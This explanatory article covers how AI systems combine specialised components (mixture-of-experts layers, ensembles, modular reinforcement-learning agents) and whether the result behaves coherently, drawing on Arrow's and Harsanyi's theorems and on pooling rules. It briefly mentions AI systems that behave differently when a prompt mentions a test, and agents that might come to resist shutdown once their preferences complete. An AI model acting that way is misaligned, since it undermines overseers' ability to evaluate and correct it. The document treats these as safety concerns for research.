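# Specialised components inside one AI system: how their outputs are combined, and whether the result behaves coherently

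## What is combined, how it is combined, and what coherence means

Many artificial intelligence systems combine the outputs of several parts into one output. A language model may contain hundreds of small networks, only a few of which process any given word. A game-playing program may keep a separate set of estimates for each object it has to collect or avoid. An operator may put the same question to one model eight times and keep the most common answer. Each part is called a *component*, and the mechanism that combines their outputs is called the *arbiter*. An arbiter can be as simple as a sum or as elaborate as a second model that picks the better of two arguments.

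People who write about these systems often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a component has an aim of its own, so that the system resembles a group of agents. The second is whether the system as a whole pursues the same ends from one occasion to the next. Answering the first does not settle the second. If a committee has good rules, it may follow a steady course for years even though its members have opposed interests. A single undivided network may still contradict itself within an hour.

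### Origins

The idea of combining specialised components comes from both psychology and engineering. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind is built from many simple agents. According to the summary in *DialogueReason* (2025), each agent performs a basic function, and complex mental processes arise from their interaction.

The engineering source is *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, a short 1991 paper by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. They started from the problem that a single neural network learning several different subtasks tends to learn slowly, because the adjustments for one subtask disturb what it has learned for another. They instead used several small "expert" networks, with a gating network that determined which expert should handle each case. They tested this approach on distinguishing four vowels in recordings of 75 speakers.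 Mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks, but reached the training target in about half as many passes through the data.

The experts in these early systems divided the work in ways a person could name. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), Nowlan and Hinton extended the task to ten vowels and, in one version, gave the gating network the speaker's identity. In a typical run, one expert handled over 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. The mixture also had a lower error rate than a single network given the same inputs. When both received only the two main resonance frequencies of each vowel, the error rate was 13.9% for the mixture and 21.8% for the single network.

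### The mixture-of-experts layer

In 1991 the mixture of experts was the whole model. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) made it one layer of a language model, with a separate combination of experts chosen at every position in the text. Most of the largest open models now follow this pattern.

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, which successive layers transform. In a mixture-of-experts layer, n small networks stand side by side. A learned function, the *router*, gives each expert a score for the token at hand. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

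y = Σ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gives to that expert. Experts outside the top k have weight zero, so the computer skips them. This lets a model hold far more parameters (learned numbers) than it uses on any one token, which is the reason for the design.

For example, a layer might have four experts and k = 2, and receive a token whose vector is (1, 2). Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic.

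1. The router holds one short list of numbers for each expert and multiplies it with the token's vector. Let the lists be (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The scores are then 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0.
2. The two highest scores belong to experts 1 and 3. Experts 2 and 4 do not run.
3. A function called softmax turns the two scores into weights: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731 for expert 1 and 2.718 / 10.107 = 0.269 for expert 3.
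4. The chosen experts process the token. Suppose expert 1 returns (4, −2) and expert 3 returns (0, 6).
5. The layer returns 0.731 × (4, −2) + 0.269 × (0, 6) = (2.92, 0.15).

In the second entry, the two experts' outputs have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The next layer receives only their combined output.

This recipe, softmax over the top-scoring experts, is the one that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, used for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. Other models compute the weights differently. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out the common options: softmax over all the experts' scores, or a sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, and in either case an optional rescaling so that the chosen weights sum to 1. With the same four scores and the same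 expert outputs, the choice matters a good deal:

| How the router computes its weights | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the two chosen scores | 0.731 | 0.269 | (2.92, 0.15) |
| Softmax over all four scores, no rescaling | 0.609 | 0.224 | (2.44, 0.13) |
| Sigmoid, then rescaling | 0.546 | 0.454 | (2.19, 1.63) |

The cut-off at k also makes the layer's output discontinuous in principle. If expert 2's score rose gradually from 0.5 past 1.0, expert 3 would suddenly drop out and the output would jump. Shazeer and colleagues described such jumps as "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause trouble in practice.

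Mixtral has 32 such layers with two experts active in each, so each token passes through 64 expert computations, and different tokens may take different paths. The model holds 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Later models have many more experts, each smaller. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion. In its first few layers, a fixed formula rather than a learned one assigns experts according to the token's identity.

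*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that much the same group of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject tested. The word "expert" is therefore often misleading, because it suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry.

### Ensembles, and agents made of modules

An *ensemble* is several models, or several samples from one model, that attempt the same task and whose outputs are used to produce one answer. Language models usually pick each next token partly at random, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. To score Mixtral on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues drew eight solutions to each problem and took the majority answer as the model's. This kind of ensemble combines a model's outputs, whatever components the model has inside, and all eight samples come from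 the same network with the same experts.

A modular agent divides the task itself, usually in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the *reward*, which it receives after each step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward to expect after taking a given action now and following some policy from then on. A program with the right Q-values can act well by choosing the action with the highest one.

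Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game called Pac-Boy. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gains 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two ghosts. The fruit, player and ghosts can be arranged in about 10²⁸ ways, too many for a table of values. They therefore split the reward among *modules* (which they call "advisors"), each of which receives only the information relevant to its share of the reward. At every step, each module outputs Q-values for the four directions, and the arbiter adds these up for each direction and picks the one with the highest sum. Suppose a fruit module gives east a value of 1.0 and north 0.8, while a ghost module gives them −4 and −0.5. The sums are −3 for east and 0.3 for north, so the player goes north.

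Laroche and colleagues point out that their scheme generalises the ensemble. In an ensemble, such as eight samples from Mixtral, every component attempts the same problem. In their scheme, the components can learn to value different things, so the ghost module gets no reward for fruit.

### Arguments inside one model, and between several

Some components exist only as passages in the text a model writes. Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write out long working before they answer, and this working often reads like a dispute. One passage proposes a method, the next begins with "Wait" and raises an objection, and a later one tries a counterexample. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes these passages as implicit simulations of several perspectives with different personalities and expertise. *DialogueReason* explicitly links them to Minsky and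 suggests reading each "Wait" as a reflection agent's contribution. A single network writes all the passages, and it also acts as the arbiter because it writes the final answer after processing them.

In a system of several models, each part is a complete model that could work alone. Two models might draft answers to a medical question, read each other's drafts and revise their own, and then a third model picks one. In a simpler version, a router sends short requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This router chooses once per request, whereas the router in a mixture-of-experts layer chooses for every token.

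*DeepSeek-V4* uses the word "expert" in two senses, which can mislead readers. Its developers trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, optimising each against reward models suited to its field. They then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. The separate models were used only in training and do not run when a user asks a question. The final model is still a mixture-of-experts model, but the experts in that term are subnetworks inside it.

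### The rules of arbitration

Six rules cover nearly all of these designs.

- **Selection.** The arbiter picks one component and passes on its output. The 1991 gating network worked this way, and so does a product that routes each request to one model.
- **Weighted sum.** The arbiter multiplies each output by a weight and adds. Mixture-of-experts layers do this with vectors and modular agents with Q-values. When the outputs are probability distributions, statisticians call it linear pooling.
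- **Product.** The arbiter raises each component's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them and rescales the result to sum to one. This is logarithmic pooling.
- **Vote.** Each component names its favourite, and the option with the most votes wins. Variants count full rankings.
- **Auction.** Each component bids for control, and the highest bidder's action goes through. In many versions the winner pays, which discourages inflated bids.
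- **Discussion with a judge.** Components exchange arguments in text, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides.

The choice of rule can matter more than anything about the components. Let three components assign probabilities to three actions, and let the system take whichever action comes out highest:

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Component B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
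| Component C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.33 | **0.37** | 0.30 |
| Product, equal weights | 0 | 0.45 | **0.55** |

The system goes left if it takes a vote among the components, goes right if it adds their scores, and waits if it multiplies them. The vote leaves out how strongly C favours right, which is why right wins the sum. In the product, C's zero rules out left, and waiting wins although no component ranks it first. An auction would follow the highest bidder, and a judge might pick any of the three actions. Someone who knew the three components perfectly but not the arbiter could not predict what the system would do.

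### When a component counts as a sub-policy

Describing components as "subagents" or "inner voices" makes several claims about them that are worth testing separately. A component is a *sub-policy*, a policy within the larger one, to the extent that it meets three criteria. First, it proposes actions, so its output would be a decision if no other component had any influence. For a language model, an action is a token or a finished answer. Second, it has its own objective, which can conflict with the objectives of other components. Third, it can change its output in response to what the other components do. Worries about internal conflict depend largely on this third criterion, because components that cannot react to one another cannot bargain or collude.

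| Design | Proposes actions | Own objective | Can respond to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a language-model layer | No: it supplies part of an intermediate vector | Doubtful | Not within its layer |
| Sample in an ensemble | Yes, a full answer | No: all share one | No, if drawn independently |
| Module with its own reward | Yes, a value for every action | Yes | Depends on how it plans |
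| Voice in reasoning text | Yes, in words | Doubtful: one network, one training signal | Yes: later text builds on earlier text |
| One model among several | Yes | Depends on training and instructions | Yes, if it reads the others' output |

Modules come closest to passing all three, and their entry on response depends on how they compute Q-values, which require an assumption about what happens after the present action. In the arrangement that Laroche and colleagues call egocentric, each module computes its values as though it alone would control every later step, and so ignores the other modules. In their "empathic" alternative, each module predicts what the arbiter will do given all the modules' reports. An empathic module does take the others into account, but only through their effect on the joint decision.

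The experts in a language model are the doubtful case, and the argument over them goes back to 1991. Jacobs and colleagues wrote of the "goal of a local expert", meaning the error that training reduces for that expert, and showed that this goal depends on how the arbiter uses the experts' outputs. Suppose the correct output is 10, one expert produces 12, another produces 6, and the gate weights them equally. If the system blends the outputs, it gets 9, so training pushes both experts upward, even the one that is already too high. Jacobs and colleagues called this cooperation, because each expert learns to fill the gap that the others leave. They called it competition when the system instead picks one expert at random according to the gate's weights. Training then compares each output with the target separately, so the 12 comes down, the 6 goes up, and the gate shifts weight toward the first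 expert because its error is smaller.

Present-day layers blend the outputs of only a few experts at a time by adding them together, which is the cooperative arrangement. Unlike the vowel experts, an expert in the middle of a network has no correct output to match. Shazeer and colleagues trained all parts of their network jointly, and the usual measure of error is a single number for how badly the whole model predicted the next token. Experts have no separate scores that could improve while the model's gets worse. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) notes that once training has fixed the parameters, the model's error depends only on the experts that the router selected.

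Shazeer and colleagues found that routers drift toward using the same few experts, because the favoured experts train faster and are then chosen even more often. This feedback loop is enough to explain the drift, which looks like a contest for influence even though experts have no means of bidding for tokens. To counter it, they added a penalty to the overall loss that encourages equal use of the experts. The penalty applies to the system as a whole and gives no expert an aim.

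The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model do not propose actions, and they very probably do not have separate objectives, because developers train them together on one loss. Such training does not logically rule out parts that work at cross purposes, but only inspection of trained models could show that such parts exist.

### Four senses of coherence

"Coherent" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a system can have one kind without the others.

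Coherence can mean *giving the same answer on repeated runs*. One way to measure this is to ask a model the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. Researchers who study errors measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Taking a majority vote over samples raises agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong.

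Coherence can mean that a system makes no cyclic or self-defeating choices. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can explain its behaviour, and someone could charge it a small fee for each swap indefinitely. A system can also defeat itself without being exploited. Laroche and colleagues give an example with two egocentric modules, each with a goal that the agent can reach in one step, after which the game ends. If both goals are worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, going for either goal has a total value of 1, because the other module gets nothing. Staying put has a value of 0.9 to each module, because each module's estimate assumes that the next step will go toward its own goal, and the arbiter adds these values to get 1.8. The agent therefore stays put, and because the sums are the same at every step, it never reaches either goal. Such a state is called an *attractor*.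 It resembles the puzzle of the donkey that starves between food and water, except that it does not depend on a tie. Adding randomness does not fix the problem, but in this example a discount factor below 0.5 would.

One kind of coherence is keeping the same goal throughout a long task. An assistant asked to rewrite a program to use less memory may, by the fifth of six hours of work, be improving speed instead because it has lost the original instruction among thousands of lines of its own notes. Each decision can look sensible on its own, and the failure appears only when someone compares late actions with the first request.

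One part of coherence is pursuing the same goal across contexts. A system may pursue one goal when the request is in English and another when it is in Korean, or behave differently when the prompt mentions a test. Designs with a router can fail this way because a change of context can change which components act.

The last three senses make up *goal coherence*, which is behaviour that one stable set of preferences could explain across time and contexts. Agreement between repeated runs is a poor guide to goal coherence. The agent in the attractor would get a perfect score because it does the same thing on every run. A delivery robot that picks at random between two equally short routes would score badly, even though it takes every parcel to the right door.

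## Theory: when several sets of preferences can act as one

Suppose an agent has three modules and must choose among three actions, A, B and C. Module 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, module 2 ranks them B, C, A, and module 3 ranks them C, A, B. An arbiter takes a majority vote on each pair of actions. Modules 1 and 3 rank A above B, modules 1 and 2 rank B above C, and modules 2 and 3 rank C above A. The agent as a whole therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although no module's own ranking contains a cycle.

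When pairwise votes form a cycle, the arbiter has to stop at some point, so the order of the votes decides what the agent does. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, starting with A and B leads to C, because A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. A programmer could therefore change the agent's behaviour by reordering the list of actions, without changing any module.

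### Arrow's theorem and modules with different goals

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule would not get rid of the difficulty. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into one group ranking, and asked for four properties:

- Whatever rankings the voters hold, the rule returns a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If every voter places X above Y, so does the group ranking.
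- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, wherever the other options stand.
- No voter is a dictator, whose every preference becomes the group's.

With three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule has all four properties. Majority voting on pairs of options lacks the first, and rules that award points for each place in a ranking lack the third. Suppose three modules rank the actions A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with two points for first place and one for second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the agent takes B. If C then becomes unavailable, A beats B by three first places to two, and the agent switches to A even though every module still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

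Cycles do not arise if the modules' rankings differ in a sufficiently regular way. For example, suppose the actions are speeds, and each module ranks one speed highest and the others lower the further they are from it. A majority vote among an odd number of modules then never produces a cycle. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every combination of rankings, and a designer who knows that some combinations cannot occur may not need such a rule.

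Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied social choice theory to modular agents. The modules correspond to voters, the actions to candidates, and the arbiter to the voting rule. Researchers had already built a range of arbiters for agents whose modules all pursue the same goal. Bhat and colleagues argued that real problems more often involve modules with different and possibly conflicting goals, and they derived an impossibility result for extending the single-goal methods to that case.

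The assumption at stake is that the modules' numbers are comparable. If every module estimates the same reward, a value of 5 means the same thing in each, and the arbiter can add. Suppose that the three modules from the voting cycle report values on one common scale:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Module 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | **23** | 12 |

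The rankings are the same as before, but the sums put B first, A second and C third. Ranking options by their sums cannot produce a cycle. A common reward scale thus removes Arrow's restriction that the arbiter may use only rankings. The arbiter can take into account that if it chooses B over A, module 1 loses only one point while module 2 gains ten.

If the modules have different goals, the scale of each module's reward is usually arbitrary. If every value module 3 reports is multiplied by ten, it still ranks the actions C, A, B and would act the same if it were alone. But the sums become 60, 59 and 102, so the agent now takes C. One could require that changing one module's units must not affect the decision, but then the numbers add nothing to the rankings. When an arbiter compares two actions, each module contributes only the gap between its two values. A change of units can make that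 gap any size but can't reverse it, so the arbiter can use only which of the two actions each module ranks higher.

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in practice, agents that add up module rewards perform worse when the reward scales are not comparable, so programmers cannot write modules separately and then combine them without adjustment. Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, which does not assume comparable preferences but requires the programmer to state the trade-offs between subproblems. The method does not derive these trade-offs from the modules, so someone outside the system still has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

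### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the positive counterpart to Arrow's result in 1955. In the version given by Skalse and Abate (2024) in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, the theorem assumes that each member of a group has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and judges uncertain prospects by their expected utility. It assumes that the group as a whole does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions.

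The members now supply not just rankings but utilities, which describe how they would choose between gambles. The weights serve as exchange rates between one member's units and another's, but the theorem does not determine them. For example, if Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, each might get a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it equally scores 20. Sharing scores highest when r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 Alice gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does. All three policies are coherent, including the one that gives Bob nothing.

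Skalse and Abate proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. In their setting, an agent receives several rewards, and a rule ranks all its possible policies by how well they do on each. They showed that a single reward, depending only on the current state and action, can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed that there were finitely many outcomes and that every gamble over them was available, whereas an agent can have infinitely many possible histories and can bring about only some of the gambles over them.

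Many sensible rules fail this test. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces a strict order of priority, in which the second reward matters only between policies that tie on the first. The same is true of judging a policy by the reward it does worst on, counting how many rewards reach a set threshold, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another. For example, suppose an agent judged by its worst reward can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step. If it has just earned one unit of the first, it should now earn the second, and vice versa. The right action depends on the past, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot capture the rule.

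Such behaviour need not be erratic. The worst-reward rule gives every policy a score, so its preferences contain no cycles, and a record of past rewards is enough to carry it out. But it violates expected utility theory, under which a coin toss between two equally good policies is as good as either one. The rule scores a policy that yields (1, 0) and one that yields (0, 1) both at zero, but it scores a coin toss between them at 0.5, because the toss yields (0.5, 0.5) in expectation.

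The result also depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward only has to make a given policy come out best, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy takes a fixed action in each state. They prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank worse policies correctly. Finding a reward that fits a finished agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stable goals, since some reward will fit almost any consistent behaviour, including standing still.

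Adding the modules' values gives the value of the combined reward only if all the values are calculated for the same future behaviour. The attractor with two goals does not meet this condition, because each egocentric module's values are calculated as if the agent will head for that module's goal next, and the agent cannot head for both. The sum for staying put is therefore not the value of any policy the agent could follow, so the example is not a counterexample to Harsanyi's theorem.

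Components with identical goals may still fail to coordinate if they choose separately. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a game in which all players receive the same payoff reduces to an ordinary decision problem for a central planner, but not for players who learn independently. Suppose that two robot arms succeed if both push left or both push right. A planner picks one of these pairs, but two independent arms may push in opposite directions because their shared payoff gives them no reason to prefer one plan over the other.

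### The dispute over committees with a veto

An arbiter may also refuse to trade one member's interests against another's. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, defended this possibility in his essay *Why Subagents?*. His example was an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and won't swap it for the other. It is like a committee in which every member has a veto. Its preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would switch pizzas if paid a penny, but the committee would not, because one member would still be worse off.

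Such a committee avoids sure losses because it accepts a swap only if no member's utility falls, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started minus a fee. Wentworth concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit without maximising any single utility function. He gave the real example of financial markets, where traders with fixed preferences can end up with different holdings at the same prices, depending on how earlier trades distributed the wealth. He also argued that any system with incomplete preferences can be described as a committee of utility maximisers if nobody can exploit it.

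Four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that nothing is wrong with such preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a co-author, argues that the committee passes up gains that all its members would welcome. The example has two people, David and John, choosing a pizza together. Each topping has a utility for each of them:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
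| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits this pattern. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference both of them have for pepperoni.

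The proposed remedy is a contract in which David and John each give up a veto. Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, and David averages 2 while John averages 1.5. If both drop their vetoes, the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

The bargain is less even if the two opportunities come up at different rates. If the chance to swap mushroom for anchovy comes up a quarter of the time and the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni three quarters, David averages 2.5 with the vetoes and 2.25 without them, so he would not sign. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this with a lottery when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then expect to end up with anchovy three quarters of the time, as before,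 and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the remaining quarter. Both gain 0.25 on average. As long as any such gap in the preferences remains, another contract of this kind can improve the outcome. When none remains, the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

The essay presents this as an intuitive argument and lists several weak points. For example, its committee members look only one swap ahead when they vote but plan for the future when they sign the contract, and they all have the same expectations about which offers will come. A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* makes the more basic objection that the argument covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto on each swap. The critic agrees that this rule leads to inferior results but denies that every rule does. An agent with incomplete preferences could compare whole sequences of swaps and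 rule out any that leaves all members worse off than another available one. If it saw both offers coming, it could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without ever deciding how anchovy compares with either.

The objection seems right about the general claim. A short-sighted veto wastes opportunities, and contracts are one way to recover them, but this does not show that every system that wastes nothing must have complete preferences. This matters in practice because, as *Why Not Subagents?* recounts, the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist shutdown. If every such agent had a reason to complete its preferences, these agents would tend to lose that safeguard.

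How far this applies to a given system depends on whether something in it can serve as the contract. A module with fixed values cannot be bound to stop blocking options, but *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a designer, evolution or the training process could achieve the same effect by adjusting the preferences beforehand. Whether this happens in a trained system depends on whether training rewards such adjustments. Wentworth's description of incomplete preferences as a committee is about behaviour. A single network could behave the same way, so the description does not show that a system contains a committee.

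### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's weighted sum has problems when the members expect different things to happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how a machine should act for two parties with different utilities and different beliefs. He required its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off, by that party's own estimate, without making the other worse off.

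His example again involves Alice, Bob and their cake. A robot will divide the cake between them, and its sensor will register the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90% sure of red, and Bob is 90% sure of green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always shares the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it registers red and to Bob when it registers green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

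No fixed weighting of the two utilities produces the bet, as Critch and Russell (2017) show case by case in *Servant of Many Masters*. If Alice's weight is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always shares. Whatever the colour, it gives everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3 and everything to Bob if her weight is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot may break ties by colour, but one of the parties still expects at most 20.

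Critch's theorem describes the policies that do work. At each step the machine picks the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(observations) is the probability party 1 assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 expects from the action. If the weights start equal, a red reading multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

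The shift can become extreme over many observations. If one party assigns probability 0.8 to each of ten events that occur and the other assigns 0.5, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 1.6 each time, or about 110 in all. If they started with equal weights, the worse forecaster ends with less than 1% of the total. When the parties have the same beliefs, the factors cancel out, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

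The shift happens because a Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single imaginary decision problem. In that problem, a hidden coin toss at the start determines whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utility are the right ones, and the machine learns about the coin from what it observes. Its objective therefore never changes, but someone who watched only whose interests it served would see its priorities move from one party to the other. A change of priorities can thus be part of a consistent plan, which complicates any test that treats a shift in apparent goals as a sign of incoherence.

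Critch stresses that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves only Alice meets it. The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, and it does not prevent a party from misreporting its beliefs to gain influence. Critch and Russell add that the arrangement holds only if the parties remain willing to honour it after the machine has settled their bets, and Bob has a reason to object once the cake turns out to be red.

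Different degrees of patience cause a similar problem even when beliefs agree. Suppose two modules value the same reward but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 per step, and the arbiter averages their values. If the agent can have 10 now or 15 one step later, taking the 10 scores 10 and waiting scores 15 × 0.6 = 9, so it takes the 10. Two steps earlier, the same options score 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 and 15 × 0.378 = 5.67, so the agent plans to wait, but it abandons that plan when the time comes to choose. The patient module alone would always wait and the impatient one would always take the 10, so the reversal comes entirely from averaging their values afresh at every step. To stick to the plan, the arbiter would have to triple the patient module's relative weight with each step, much as Critch's machine shifts weight to the better forecaster.

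### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Language models produce probabilities rather than utilities, and an arbiter can combine these by linear or logarithmic pooling. With weights β₁ and β₂ that sum to 1, and Z as the rescaling factor, the formulas for two members are:

Linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ / Z

Let two members have opposite favourites and the same middle option, and give them equal weights:

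| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | **0.35** | 0.30 | **0.35** |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | **0.38** | 0.31 |

For outcome 1, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of 0.6 × 0.1, which is 0.245. Outcomes 2 and 3 give 0.3 and 0.245. Dividing each by their total, 0.79, gives the last row. Only the logarithmic pool favours the compromise, because a low probability from either member greatly reduces the product. The difference matters most if the system takes the most likely outcome. If it draws an outcome at random, both pools are close to an even three-way split, and the choice will vary widely from run to run.

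Linear pooling is equivalent to choosing one member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling is closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the pooled probability is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the members' probabilities. If we treat log-probability as utility, logarithmic pooling adds up the members' weighted utilities and turns the total back into probabilities.

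Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build a theory of composite agents on this idea. An agent, in their theory, is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the probabilities express what it favours as well as what it predicts. An agent's welfare is the expected logarithm of its own probabilities. They compare an agent's welfare under the pooled distribution P with its welfare under its own distribution Pᵢ:

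Δᵢ = Σ P(o) · log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) · log Pᵢ(o), summed over all outcomes

An agent benefits from joining the group if Δᵢ is positive. Lee and colleagues then ask when every member can benefit at once.

In the example above, neither member does. The natural logarithms of member 1's probabilities are −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303. Their average is −0.898 when weighted by member 1's own probabilities and −1.330 when weighted by the logarithmic pool's, so member 1 loses 0.432. By symmetry, member 2 loses the same amount. Although the pool favours the compromise, both members are worse off under this theory.

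A pair with a shared favourite does better. Give member 1 the probabilities (0.19, 0.80, 0.01) and member 2 the mirror image, (0.01, 0.80, 0.19). Their logarithmic pool is about (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and both gain slightly:

| Change in each member's welfare | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite favourites: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and mirror image | −0.432 | −0.448 |
| Shared favourite: (0.19, 0.80, 0.01) and mirror image | **+0.031** | −0.265 |

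Both members of this pair favour outcome 2, but they disagree about which alternative is tolerable. The product suppresses both alternatives and moves their probability to outcome 2. Lee and colleagues account for the result with an identity in which Δᵢ equals the entropy of the member's distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus the divergence of the pool from the member. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the divergence is never negative. A member therefore gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than the divergence. For this pair, Δᵢ = 0.540 − 0.389 − 0.120 = 0.031.

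### When every member can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool of two different agents cannot benefit one of them without harming the other. The pooled probability of the first outcome always lies between the agents' own probabilities. For example, if the agents assign it 0.6 and 0.8, a pool with equal weights assigns it about 0.71. Both agents consider this outcome the likelier one, so both are better off when its probability is higher. Pooling therefore benefits the agent at 0.6 and harms the agent at 0.8. If the agents' probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.5, the pool lowers the probability of the outcome each considers likelier, and both are worse off.

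Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. For two members, the weighted total β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ equals −β₁β₂ times the sum of two divergences, member 1 from member 2 and member 2 from member 1. Both divergences are positive if the members differ, so the total is negative and at least one member must lose. The same calculation works for larger groups, pair by pair.

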